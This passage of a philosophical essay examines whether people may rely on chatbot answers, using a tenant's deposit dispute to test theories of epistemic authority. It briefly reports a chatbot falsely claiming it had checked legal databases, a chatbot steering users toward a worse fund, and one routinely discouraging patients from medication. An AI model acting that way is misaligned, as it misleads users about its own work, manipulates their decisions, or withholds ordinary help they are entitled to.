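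Hauswald finds this hard to accept, because people's relationships with chatbots resemble novices' relationships with experts in many ways. He sees three options: denying that language models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the standard account of authority. He chooses the third. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough that the user should adopt the belief they suggest. The outputs can serve as such signs if they are reliably related to the truth.

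Bell objects that Hauswald's definition makes tree rings epistemic authorities, since they reliably show a tree's age. He thinks authority must be more than reliability. But Zagzebski already calls thermometers authorities of a kind, and calling tree rings authorities is no stranger. Bell also suggests that philosophers may have made up the category for their own purposes, in which case no single definition is the true one. If so, the tree-ring example shows that Hauswald's definition is broad, but not that it is wrong.

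Mizrahi rejects Hauswald's revision for two reasons. One is that language models may be "bullshit machines". In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, bullshit is speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and Mizrahi thinks that such outputs don't deserve epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

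A thermometer can be accurate without caring about the truth. People are accurate largely because they care about the truth, so indifference to it is a warning sign in them, but a machine may be accurate for other reasons, such as its training. In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes that we judge whether language models produce bullshit by the quality of their outputs, instead of using Frankfurt's account. The question then becomes empirical, and the answer may differ between spelling and tenancy law. Still, Mizrahi identifies a real weakness. An adviser who cared whether Maya got the right answer would probably have asked what the landlord had told her, whereas a chatbot asks only if its training makes it likely to.

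Mizrahi's other reason is that language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, and nobody can hold them to account. This is a strong objection on McMyler's view of authority, in which the speaker accepts part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief. It is much weaker against the authority of belief. A Victorian table of logarithms, for example, is as accurate as it ever was, even though nobody can now hold its compiler to account.

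*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that language models increasingly function as "epistemic agents", meaning entities that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously and shape what a society knows. Describing chatbots this way doesn't answer the objection, because a system could do both without being something anyone could sensibly blame.

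Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, criticise the idea that an accurate AI system is an expert whose predictions people are obliged to rely on. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through a thinker's intellectual abilities and character, and argue that expertise requires a kind of understanding and certain intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. According to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, an ethics institute at the University of Zurich, they conclude that AI can have only weak authority, and only in some contexts. But they think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A tenancy lawyer who uses a chatbot to find cases and then assesses them herself might form such a hybrid, but Maya probably didn't, because she took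 the answer as it stood.

Their argument may be right about expertise without settling the question of authority. Answering another critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) explain that people who compare AI with experts may mean only that it is a potential source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Majszak and Sartori add that something can perhaps be both an instrument and an expert. The distinction between authority and expertise fits the grandmother who is an authority on fish for her grandson without being an ichthyologist. A chatbot could likewise be better placed than Maya to answer questions about the general rules on deposits, even if it doesn't understand them. The lack of understanding matters most in unusual cases, where someone has to notice that the general rule may not apply.

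### What follows for Maya

| If the answer is | May she believe it by default? | Who answers for a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument reading | No, she needs her own grounds for relying on it | Maya for relying on it, and the maker if the product is faulty |
| The maker's testimony | Only as far as the maker vouches for its answers | The maker, within the same limits |
| The authors' testimony | Perhaps on the usual rule, but not on her own deposit | The authors for the rule, and none of them for the conclusion |
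| Quasi-testimony or AI-testimony | The definitions don't say | The people behind the system, in unsettled shares |
| Testimony proper | Yes for non-reductionists, no for reductionists | The chatbot in theory, though it can't make amends |

The assumptions most favorable to Maya are that the chatbot's answer is testimony proper and that non-reductionism is true. Even then, she may believe the answer by default only while she has no reason to doubt it, and the landlord's email gave her one. It was a good enough reason that she could no longer accept the answer just because the chatbot had given it. The chatbot could still have been right, since the landlord might have found damage after sending the email.

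The classification would matter more to a tenant with no such email. A non-reductionist who counted the answer as testimony could say she was justified in believing it without knowing anything about chatbots. If the answer were only an instrument reading, she would need some evidence that chatbots get such questions right.

It also affects what Maya can complain about. A solicitor who gave her the same answer without asking about earlier promises would have let her down personally. Maya can't sensibly resent the chatbot, so any complaint has to go to its maker, but the maker never told her anything about her deposit.

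## Whether the user has good grounds to trust the answer

If Maya may not believe the chatbot by default, she needs grounds of her own. Under Zagzebski's test, she has them if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the chatbot than by working the matter out herself. The test compares the chatbot with Maya, so the chatbot's accuracy alone can't settle it. A chatbot that is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions on tenancy law is worth following if Maya could only guess, but one that gets 95% of people's birthdays right is no use to her for her own birthday, which she already knows.

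Both sides of the comparison have to concern the same kind of question. Neither a chatbot's skill at programming nor Maya's skill at her job is much evidence of how well either can answer a question about deposits. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that laypeople find authority harder to recognise than expertise for this reason. A certificate can show that someone knows a field, but not that her view of a particular question is well founded.

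"Working it out herself" could mean thinking for ten seconds or spending an afternoon reading the lease and a tenants' organisation's website. The more work Maya would actually do, the better the chatbot's answers have to be for her to have good grounds to trust them.

A user can also be justified in trusting a source that turns out to be bad. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You plausibly have some justification for believing him, but you lose it when you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Had you kept your eyes closed, your trust would have remained reasonable even though he couldn't see the cars. Conversely, a user can trust an excellent chatbot without good grounds, for instance only because she likes its name. So how reliable chatbots are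 is a separate question from what a user can know about their reliability.

### How reliable current chatbots are

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, and the same five models averaged 85.8%.

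Some drop is inevitable, because the stricter measure requires 16 right answers in a row. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would manage this in only about 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The real models did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions, but those clusters are hard to predict. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any mistakes had them all on just one of the four variants. A right answer to one question is therefore weaker evidence than a user might think that the chatbot will answer a very similar question correctly.

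The wrong answers usually didn't include a warning either. One AI model that reviewed them found doubt or an alternative answer in about 19%, and a second found it in about 13%. Only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. A rarer fault, found in 8% of wrong answers, is closer to Maya's situation. The model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. A tenant with an unusual clause in her lease might likewise get the answer for a standard clause.

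A chatbot that makes unpredictable mistakes may still be right more often than the user would be alone. Volunteers working without tools answered 136 of the final questions and were individually right 90.8% of the time, though the researchers had already dropped any question that fewer than three of four volunteers could solve. Even though the questions were chosen to be easy for people and hard for models, the best models were right more often than a typical person. The volunteers did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. A user's sense that a question is easy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will get it right.

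The evidence on law is less favorable. In the lease study, *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, the better result was 84% of answers correct. By its measure of trustworthiness, one serious enough failure makes a response untrustworthy, however good the rest is. Older figures are much worse but no longer describe the chatbots people use. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2024 study in which models invented material in 58% to 88% of their answers about federal court cases, but acknowledges that models have improved enormously since.

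The paper also describes a problem that better models may not solve. People without lawyers often describe their case in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception. According to the paper, the most likely bad outcome is that the model builds on the mistaken premise. If Maya had asked how much her landlord could deduct for repainting, the model might not have challenged the assumption that he could deduct anything.

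If Maya's chatbot is right about 84% of the time on the usual rules about deposits, it is much more accurate than her guesses. But no such figure applies to a question whose answer depends on a document the chatbot never saw.

### What a novice can find out

Maya is unlikely to have read any of these studies. Goldman asks what a novice like her can learn about an expert without becoming one. In the case he considers, two putative experts disagree, and the novice has no opinions on the subject that she could use to choose between them. Goldman argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think they are good. He is replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts'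 interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about people, and the evidence available about chatbots is different.

**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't judge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. The claim that the law allows deductions for repairs is esoteric for Maya. The claim that her lease has a clause about them is exoteric, because she can read the lease in her drawer, which would expose some mistakes. For the esoteric part, a novice can watch how the experts argue. If one rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quickness and smoothness are unreliable signs, because a well-coached witness has both. A chatbot also has both, whichever side of a question it argues. Maya could open a new conversation and ask why a landlord may *not* keep a deposit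 like hers. If the case for that is equally good, the quality of the first argument was no evidence that its conclusion was right.

**Agreement.** Two experts who agree may be worth no more than one. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and he shows with probabilities why counting the followers is a mistake. Suppose X says yes, and then Y says yes too. Y's answer should raise our confidence only if this ratio is greater than 1:

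P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is true) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is false)

If we start undecided and X is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, we should be 80% confident after X says yes. If Y is as good as X and errs independently, Y is four times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no, so Y's agreement raises our confidence to 94%. If Y repeats X regardless of the truth, Y's agreement is equally likely whether the answer is yes or no, and we stay at 80%. We also stay at 80% if Y repeats X only half the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right.

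Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One way to understand this objection is that a novice often doesn't know how good X is, so if sensible people chose to follow X over someone else, their choice may be evidence that X is good. Such choices are weaker evidence for chatbots, since most people who follow a chatbot's legal advice never learn whether it was right.

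Different chatbots' errors partly overlap, so a second chatbot's agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than an independent opinion. In groups of question variants where at least three models failed, the variant with the most wrong answers accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on variants at random. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

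Asking the same chatbot again helps least where people might most rely on it. The best model in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed 2.2% of single tries, and would have failed four tries out of four on 2.1% of questions. Its mistakes, in other words, hardly ever went away on a retry. The weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, failed 31.3% of single tries but four out of four on only 16.4% of questions, so asking again would expose many of its mistakes. (Four wrong answers might also differ from one another, which would be a clue.)

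Goldman treats credentials, such as degrees and ratings, as another form of agreement, because experts award them. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a test score. We infer a lot from a person's exam results because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins programming medals, for example, can presumably count mugs. That inference fails for models, and this contrast led Kelly and colleagues to write their test. A model's high score on a hard exam is good evidence of how it will do on similar questions, but weaker evidence of how it will do on anything else, including easier tasks.

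A novice can often find out who is paying an expert. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Although a chatbot has no financial interests of its own, its maker does, and so does any business that offers it to customers.

People seem to make little use of this evidence even when they have it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as the bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers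 with a financial incentive were significantly less effective.

A chatbot's advice can also be slanted for reasons other than money. *Directional AI Advice*, a field experiment at a Chinese hospital, found that a chatbot routinely cautioned patients against using medications, and notes that designers' and regulators' choices partly shape such leanings. Such caution may be well meant, but a patient who doesn't know it is routine will take it for a judgment on her case. Nothing suggests that Maya's chatbot had a stake in her deposit.

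Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has for trusting them. Novices can check it even if they couldn't have worked out the answers themselves, because a statement that is esoteric (beyond a novice's ability to check) at one time can be exoteric (within it) at another. Few people could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell when it is running again.

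Users can check a chatbot's record on recipes, spreadsheet formulas and computer code, because they soon find out whether the answers work. They mostly can't check its answers about tenancy law unless the dispute reaches a tribunal. Goldman allows novices to extend a good record from proven experts to the people they train, and a new version of a chatbot is a bit like a trainee. But versions can differ a lot. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. A user who distrusts the newer version because the older one gave a few bad answers is judging it by a different model's record.

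Published tests are track records that other people have checked, so they can fill much of this gap, but only for a user who has heard of them or been advised by someone sensible who has.

### Magnus's argument that the usual methods fail

Magnus (2025) is more pessimistic. In *On trusting chatbots*, he argues that five methods we use to judge claims online each fail for chatbots. We consider whether the source has authority, whether it writes like someone who knows the subject, and whether the claim is plausible. We also check the source on things we already know, which he calls calibration, and compare several sources, which he calls sampling.

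He is plainly right that style is no guide to truth, since chatbots are fluent whether or not their answers are true. He thinks users can reject an answer because it is implausible. For example, when he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it once named the proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the thesis's name alone shows is wrong. But he thinks users shouldn't trust an answer because it is plausible, since the chatbot's wording doesn't distinguish a guess from a considered claim.

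Calibration, or checking a source on what the user already knows before trusting it on other things, works with people because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ended exactly where the user's does. But ChatGPT gave one user a decent account of a well-known argument about inductive risk, then several paragraphs, often terrible, about a much more obscure thesis. Anyone who trusted it on the thesis because it gave a decent account of the argument would have been misled.

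His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't look anything up. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited invented cases in a court filing. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases existed, it said it had looked them up in legal databases, though it had no access to any. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. Which of the five methods does this repair?

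It helps most with sampling. Magnus asks why anyone who will also consult traditional sources should bother with the chatbot. One good reason today is that finding the right page often takes longer than reading it. A chatbot that leads Maya to the government's page on deposits saves her time even if she believes nothing else it wrote.

She does have to read the page and notice what it covers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable. The source must support that claim for the right jurisdiction, date and kind of proceeding. For example, a real page about deposits in Scotland doesn't support a claim about a flat in Wales. The paper also notes that legal research tools that retrieve documents give fewer wrong or badly supported answers than models without retrieval, but still give some. *How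 Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines such tools claim by claim as well as answer by answer. This makes sense because a sound paragraph can contain one sentence that its source doesn't support.

Kelly and colleagues' calibration results support Magnus only in part. Failing one question only weakly predicted whether a model would fail a close variant, so users can learn little from past answers about where the next mistake will be, though they can still learn a good deal about how many mistakes to expect. I should trust a model that gets 97% of such questions right more than one that gets 69%, even if I can't tell which of either model's answers are wrong.

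Magnus argues, more fundamentally, that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world, and so can't be concerned with truth. He may be right about how chatbots work internally. He also expected that some contexts would always cause even a good chatbot to make mistakes, and they still do. But models built this way have become far more accurate than his examples would suggest.

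He adapts a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins and concludes that we shouldn't trust chatbots without a reason we could explain clearly. He doesn't claim to have proved that they can never deserve trust. Maya could meet his standard by explaining that the chatbot scored over 80% in tests on questions like hers, that she gave it all her papers, and that the page it linked to gives the same answer. Its confident tone would be a weak reason, though she could explain that clearly too.

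### Whether following wrong advice is irrational

In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people followed about four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers, and participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments seem to have copied nearly all of the AI's answers. Still, Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, which is why they looked for questions the AI got wrong.

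Marcoccia and colleagues never showed participants the name of the model. When the researchers tried three leading models on the same six questions, all three failed the hardest but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models therefore had fair grounds to expect a right answer. If she trusted a wrong one, she was unlucky but not careless, like a shopper who gets a forged banknote from a cash machine and doesn't check it. Even the participants' average confidence of 76 out of 100 looks reasonable for a source expected to be right three times in four.

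Using the chatbot may have improved people's scores in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, even though about half its answers were wrong. Unpaid participants who consulted it at least twice got 77.2% of questions right when it was right and 26.8% when it was wrong, an average of 52%. Those who consulted it once or never got 44.7%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different kinds of people, but using the chatbot doesn't appear to have lowered the heavy users' scores overall.

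With payment and feedback, heavy users lost their advantage, averaging about 63% compared with 64.6% for the others. On a question that everyone had to answer without the chatbot, people with payment and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the rest. A chatbot that is right half the time is therefore more accurate than people without payment and feedback, but less accurate than people with them.

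Zagzebski's test asks for a *conscientious* judgment, so the fair comparison is between the chatbot and what Maya would achieve if she tried. If she could compare it with a half-hearted attempt, nearly any chatbot would pass, and laziness would become a ground for trust. Someone doing an unpaid puzzle may still have a good practical excuse for not trying, since nothing depends on the answer. That would excuse typing in the chatbot's answer, but not being sure of it.

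Feedback weakens the other excuse, that participants couldn't have known the chatbot was unreliable. How quickly it does so depends on what they believed beforehand. If a participant initially thinks the chatbot is nine times as likely to be right 95% of the time as to be right half the time, she should still be about 76% confident that it is the more accurate kind after it gets one of the first three questions wrong. If it gets two wrong, she should be only about 15% confident. The test had seven questions, one of them without the chatbot, so some people followed a wrong answer before they had seen much reason to doubt it. By the last questions, the excuse no longer applied to anyone who had seen the chatbot fail at least twice and still copied its answers without checking them.

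Some people also seem to have had doubts all along. When money was at stake, Marcoccia and colleagues' participants asked for the AI's advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in one experiment), although nobody had told them that it was unreliable. The researchers conclude that AI had affected people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it. If so, some of those who followed wrong advice did so despite their doubts, which is harder to excuse than following it without any.

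To judge whether someone was irrational to follow a chatbot's answer, we need to know what reasons she had to trust it. A wrong answer doesn't show that she was irrational, and neither does the fact that users often follow the chatbot's answers.

### Sorting the cases

These questions sort most cases:

1. Was the chatbot likely to do better on this question than the user would if she tried? This depends on its accuracy with similar questions and on whether it had the relevant facts.
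2. Did she have evidence for that, such as earlier answers she had checked, published tests, or a linked page she had read?
3. Did she overlook a warning that she already had, such as a document that pointed the other way, a recent mistake, or a maker with something to sell?
4. Would checking have been cheap, given what was at stake?

Whether the answer was right comes last, because it separates only the first two verdicts below.

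| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justified deference | She had good grounds and overlooked no warning, and the answer was right | An office worker asks for a spreadsheet formula. Dozens of earlier ones worked when she tested them, and so does this one. |
| Excusable error | She had equally good grounds, but the answer was wrong | A participant who has done well with chatbots on similar puzzles follows a wrong answer to the first question, which the experimenters planted. |
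| Careless deference | She had poor grounds, overlooked a warning or skipped a cheap check that mattered, whether or not the answer was right | A participant learns that two of the last three answers he copied were wrong, and copies the next one unread. |
| Unjustified distrust | She rejected the answer despite good grounds for it and nothing better to go on | A chatbot gives a tenant her notice period and links to the government's page. She ignores both and goes by a neighbour's guess. |

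The chatbot was probably much better placed than Maya to know the usual rule about deductions. If she had some evidence of that, she was justified in believing its answer. If she was only going by its tone, she was careless but probably right. She was careless either way to trust it on whether her own landlord could keep her deposit, because she had the email and knew that the chatbot didn't.

I would be easier on her if she had no idea that a promise in an email could affect her rights, because part of being a novice is not knowing which facts matter. But she could have pasted the email in and asked whether it mattered.

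## Whether to replace one's own reasons or weigh them

Even if Maya had good grounds for trusting the chatbot about deposits, she would still have to decide what to do with her own reasons. Under Zagzebski's preemption thesis, the chatbot's answer should replace them. Under the total evidence view, she should weigh the answer as one strong reason alongside everything else she knows, including the landlord's email.

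### The track-record argument

According to Jäger, Zagzebski's central argument for preemption is the track-record argument, which she takes from Raz. Suppose a source is right more often than I am in some field, and I make up my own mind first and then give the source's answer some extra weight. When this leads me to accept the source's answer, I am right as often as it is, but when I still disagree, I make more mistakes than it does. My record improves but stays below the source's, and I can match it only by following the source every time.

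Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot gets 90% of yes-or-no questions about deposits right, that Maya's hunches are right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, both would be right on 54, only the chatbot on 36, only Maya on 6, and neither on 4. If Maya always follows the chatbot, she gets 90 right. If she sticks to her hunch in a random half of the 42 disagreements, she gets 75 right (54 + 18 + 3). If she always sticks to her hunch, she gets 60 right.

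This is a good argument against overriding a source merely because one has an opinion, but it doesn't show that Maya should ignore her hunch. If she weighed the hunch correctly, she would realise that the chatbot is right in 36 of the 42 disagreements, so she would follow it in all of them and also get 90 right. She would differ from a preempter only in how sure she was. A preempter would be 90% sure of every answer, while Maya would be 86% sure when she and the chatbot disagreed and 93% sure when they agreed, which is how often the chatbot is right in each case.

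### When Maya's own evidence changes the verdict

The calculation is easiest with odds. Maya starts with the odds that the landlord may keep the deposit. For each new piece of evidence, she multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if he may keep the deposit than if he must repay it.

Suppose she starts with no idea whether the landlord must repay, so the odds are 1 to 1. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, is nine times as likely to say he needn't repay when that is true as when it is false. When it says he needn't, the odds that he needn't rise to 9 to 1. Her own hunch is that he must. She would have this hunch in 60% of the cases where he must repay and 40% of those where he needn't, so it multiplies the odds by two-thirds and lowers them to 6 to 1. She should be slightly less sure of the chatbot's answer, but it is still more likely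 to be right than wrong.

The email is much stronger evidence. Suppose a written promise like this one turns up 12 times as often in disputes where the landlord must repay as in disputes where he may keep the money. The odds that he may keep it are then 9 to 12, which reverses the verdict.

| What Maya counts | Odds that the landlord may keep it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
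| The chatbot's answer | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The answer and her hunch | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The answer and the email | 9 to 12 | 43% |
| The answer, her hunch and the email | 6 to 12 | 33% |

The last row applies only if her hunch has nothing to do with the email. If she has the hunch just because she remembers the promise, the hunch and the email are a single piece of evidence, and she should stop at 43%.

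The better the chatbot's record, the stronger her evidence has to be to outweigh its answer. If the chatbot is right 84% of the time, evidence slightly stronger than 5 to 1 is enough. If it is right 99% of the time, she needs evidence stronger than 99 to 1.

Even 43% is probably too high. The calculation treats the chatbot's mistakes as unrelated to the email, but a chatbot that is usually right about deposits presumably makes many of its mistakes in disputes where a document it hasn't seen changes the answer. If so, its yes should be weighted at less than 9 to 1 when the landlord has promised in writing to repay.

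The calculation would be different if Maya had pasted the email into her question. Suppose the chatbot is also right 90% of the time on questions that include such emails. Its yes would then already reflect the promise, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1, and multiplying in the email again would count it twice. She should still check that the chatbot considered the promise, because if the answer never mentions it, the chatbot may have ignored it.

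### Sources that know more and sources that judge better

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall (2004) distinguishes two reasons to defer to an expert. A "database expert" has more information, and an "analyst expert" is better at judging how one fact bears on another. Most human experts are both. A doctor has read more about rashes than her patient and is also better at telling which features of a rash matter.

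Philosophers who work with probabilities have a rule for complete deference:

C(p | the source's credence in p is x) = x

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, C stands for the person's own credences, and the upright bar means "given that". Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the rule with his local weather forecaster. If she gives rain a probability of 60%, he does too. His earlier opinion about rain does not affect the result, so the rule is a natural way to express preemption in terms of probability.

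The rule suits someone who has no relevant evidence that the source lacks. The forecaster has satellite data, and Elga has perhaps looked out of the window. For someone who has extra evidence E, Elga proposes a different rule:

C(p | the source's credence in p, given E, is x) = x

Here the person adopts the source's way of judging and also applies it to the extra evidence. Elga calls such a source a "guru" and reserves "expert" for sources that deserve complete deference.

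The chatbot was probably a better analyst than Maya, but it didn't have the email. She should therefore treat it at most as a guru and ask what it would say if it knew about the email. If her adviser were a person who had gone home for the weekend, she would have to guess the answer, and she might guess badly. For example, if the landlord promised to return the money "less any deductions", a lawyer might see no conflict between his promise and his list of repairs. But Maya can show the chatbot the email and get its answer in a minute.

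Another difficulty is that the chatbot just said yes, whereas the forecaster gives a probability. Maya can't tell from the chatbot's assured prose how likely the answer is to be right, so she has to estimate x from whatever she knows about its record.

### When the source agrees with you

Preemption is strangest when the source agrees with you. Suppose Maya had read the clause on deductions and concluded that the landlord was right before the chatbot said the same. Under the preemption thesis, she should keep the belief but base it only on the chatbot's answer and no longer on the clause.

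Jäger emphasizes such cases in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach to authority and proposes a "Socratic" one, in which an authority helps people see how much their own reasons are worth. Teachers, for example, usually want pupils to see where they were right and where they went wrong, rather than replace their reasons with "the teacher says so".

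According to Jäger's survey, Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's view and a good reason of one's own usually support a belief better together than the authority's view does alone. In the earlier example, Maya's confidence should rise from 90% to 93% when an independent hunch agrees with the chatbot. Dormandy also thinks that a belief with more support is more stable. If Maya later discovers that the chatbot often invents rules about deposits, she still has the clause in her lease to support her belief, while someone who relied only on the chatbot has no other reason for theirs.

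Preemptionists reply that the chatbot has probably considered the clause already, so Maya would be counting it twice. Jäger answers that "the lease has this clause" and "the chatbot says yes partly because of this clause" are different reasons. They are, but that doesn't settle how strongly they support the answer together. If the chatbot has given the clause its proper weight, reading it herself shouldn't make Maya more than 90% sure. She would still be wise to remember the clause in case the chatbot proves unreliable. Dormandy therefore seems right about what Maya's belief should rest on, and the preemptionists seem right about how sure she should be.

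Dormandy rejects preemption altogether, but she too thinks that a person's reasons *against* an authority's view lose all their force, provided that the source really is an authority and the person has no inside information. Nothing therefore needs to replace those reasons. This matches Raz's original account of orders, in which an order displaces only the reasons against obeying it, so a person can refrain from killing both because the law forbids it and because it is wrong.

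Jäger holds that a person understands a subject better as she sees how its parts connect and how much each reason counts. Preemption could give Maya the right answer about her deposit without improving her understanding, leaving her no better able to deal with the landlord's next message. That is a loss if she wants to argue her own case, but it hardly matters if she only wants to know whether to give up.

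### Two defences of preemption

An authority may not know your reasons. Jäger tells a story about the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński proposed an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, told him that this was nonsense and that 5,500 feet was enough. The instructor also changed the route, then took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor very likely knew best, but nothing in the story suggests that he had heard the reasons for 9,500 feet.

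Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a narrower version of preemption that allows for this. Hexsel explains in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that, on their account, an expert's view replaces a layperson's reasons only if those reasons belong to the expert's field and the layperson has no reason to think the expert has overlooked them. Grundmann adds in *Preemptive Authority* that there must be no reason to think the same evidence allows several equally rational answers.

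Constantin and Grundmann explain preemption by comparing it with a familiar way of losing a reason. Suppose some objects look red to you, and a trustworthy colleague tells you that a red lamp is shining on them. Their looking red is then no longer a reason to believe that they are red, though they may still be. Similarly, when you learn an expert's view, you gain a reason to think that someone better at assessing your evidence has already assessed it. If you then add that evidence to the expert's view yourself, your credence will differ at least slightly from the expert's. Constantin and Grundmann conclude that this would be irrational, since you have reason to think that the expert's credence is more accurate than yours.

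The last step compares the expert's credence only with the layperson's and leaves out a third credence that takes both into account. Two people can look at the same evidence and make unrelated mistakes. Suppose an accountant and a friend who is bad at arithmetic both check whether a restaurant bill adds up, and the accountant is right about such bills 90% of the time and the friend 60%. The friend's disagreement is slight evidence that the accountant made a mistake, even though both saw the same bill. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best credence in the accountant's answer when they disagree is 86%, the same as for the chatbot's answer when Maya's hunch went against it. That is only slightly below 90%, but Constantin and Grundmann's argument depends on such small differences.

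Constantin and Grundmann accept that if an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible and you see no comet in a clear sky, you may rely on your eyes. They say that the question is no longer within the astronomer's special domain, because you can answer it as well as she can. Jäger further objects that you could also answer it as well as she can if the comet appeared on time, so the astronomer would lose her authority on the question when her prediction came true.

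The narrower thesis doesn't tell Maya to disregard the email, because she knew the chatbot hadn't read it. Grundmann's examples mostly concern general questions, on which it is reasonable to assume that an expert has considered a layperson's evidence. For example, a pupil learning about relativity can assume that Einstein had noticed that events seem to be either simultaneous or not. When someone asks a chatbot about her own circumstances, it is more reasonable to assume the opposite, because the chatbot often has only what she has typed. Even Zagzebski's original thesis wouldn't help Maya much, since she couldn't conscientiously judge that the chatbot was better placed than she was to know about a promise it had never read.

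Keren defends preemption differently, by appealing to what trust involves. As Jäger summarizes the argument, Keren holds that a person who tells you something invites you to trust her, and that trusting someone means lowering your guard. Continuing to weigh your own reasons would be a precaution against her being wrong, so if you really trust her, you let her word replace them. Jäger replies that this shows at most what full trust involves, not whether full trust is rational. Trust also comes in degrees, so you can lower your guard without dropping it completely. Keren's argument is even weaker for chatbots, which may not be able to invite trust as a person does.

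### Absurd answers and corrupt experts

Jennifer Lackey is one of the firmest critics of preemption. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she concludes that nobody should ever believe preemptively, although she denies that people should always add an authority's reasons to their own. One of her objections concerns cases like the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills. If the doctor's word has replaced all your reasons about medicine, you seem to have no way to recognise that the advice is crazy.

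Zagzebski answers that you can withdraw your judgment that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann doesn't think she is entitled to this reply. If your medical reasons have no weight, you can't use them against the doctor, just as you can't use the vividness of the red to show that there is no red lamp. He thinks you need reasons from outside the doctor's field, for example that other doctors disagree with her, that she has contradicted herself, or that her claim conflicts with findings from another discipline. In his version of the case, the dose is 4,000 pills an hour, which is more than one a second, so you can tell by arithmetic alone that nobody could swallow them.

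When there is no such outside evidence, Grundmann accepts that a layperson should believe the expert, however absurd the claim seems. He points out that absurd-sounding claims can be true. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it would sit 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost no gap.

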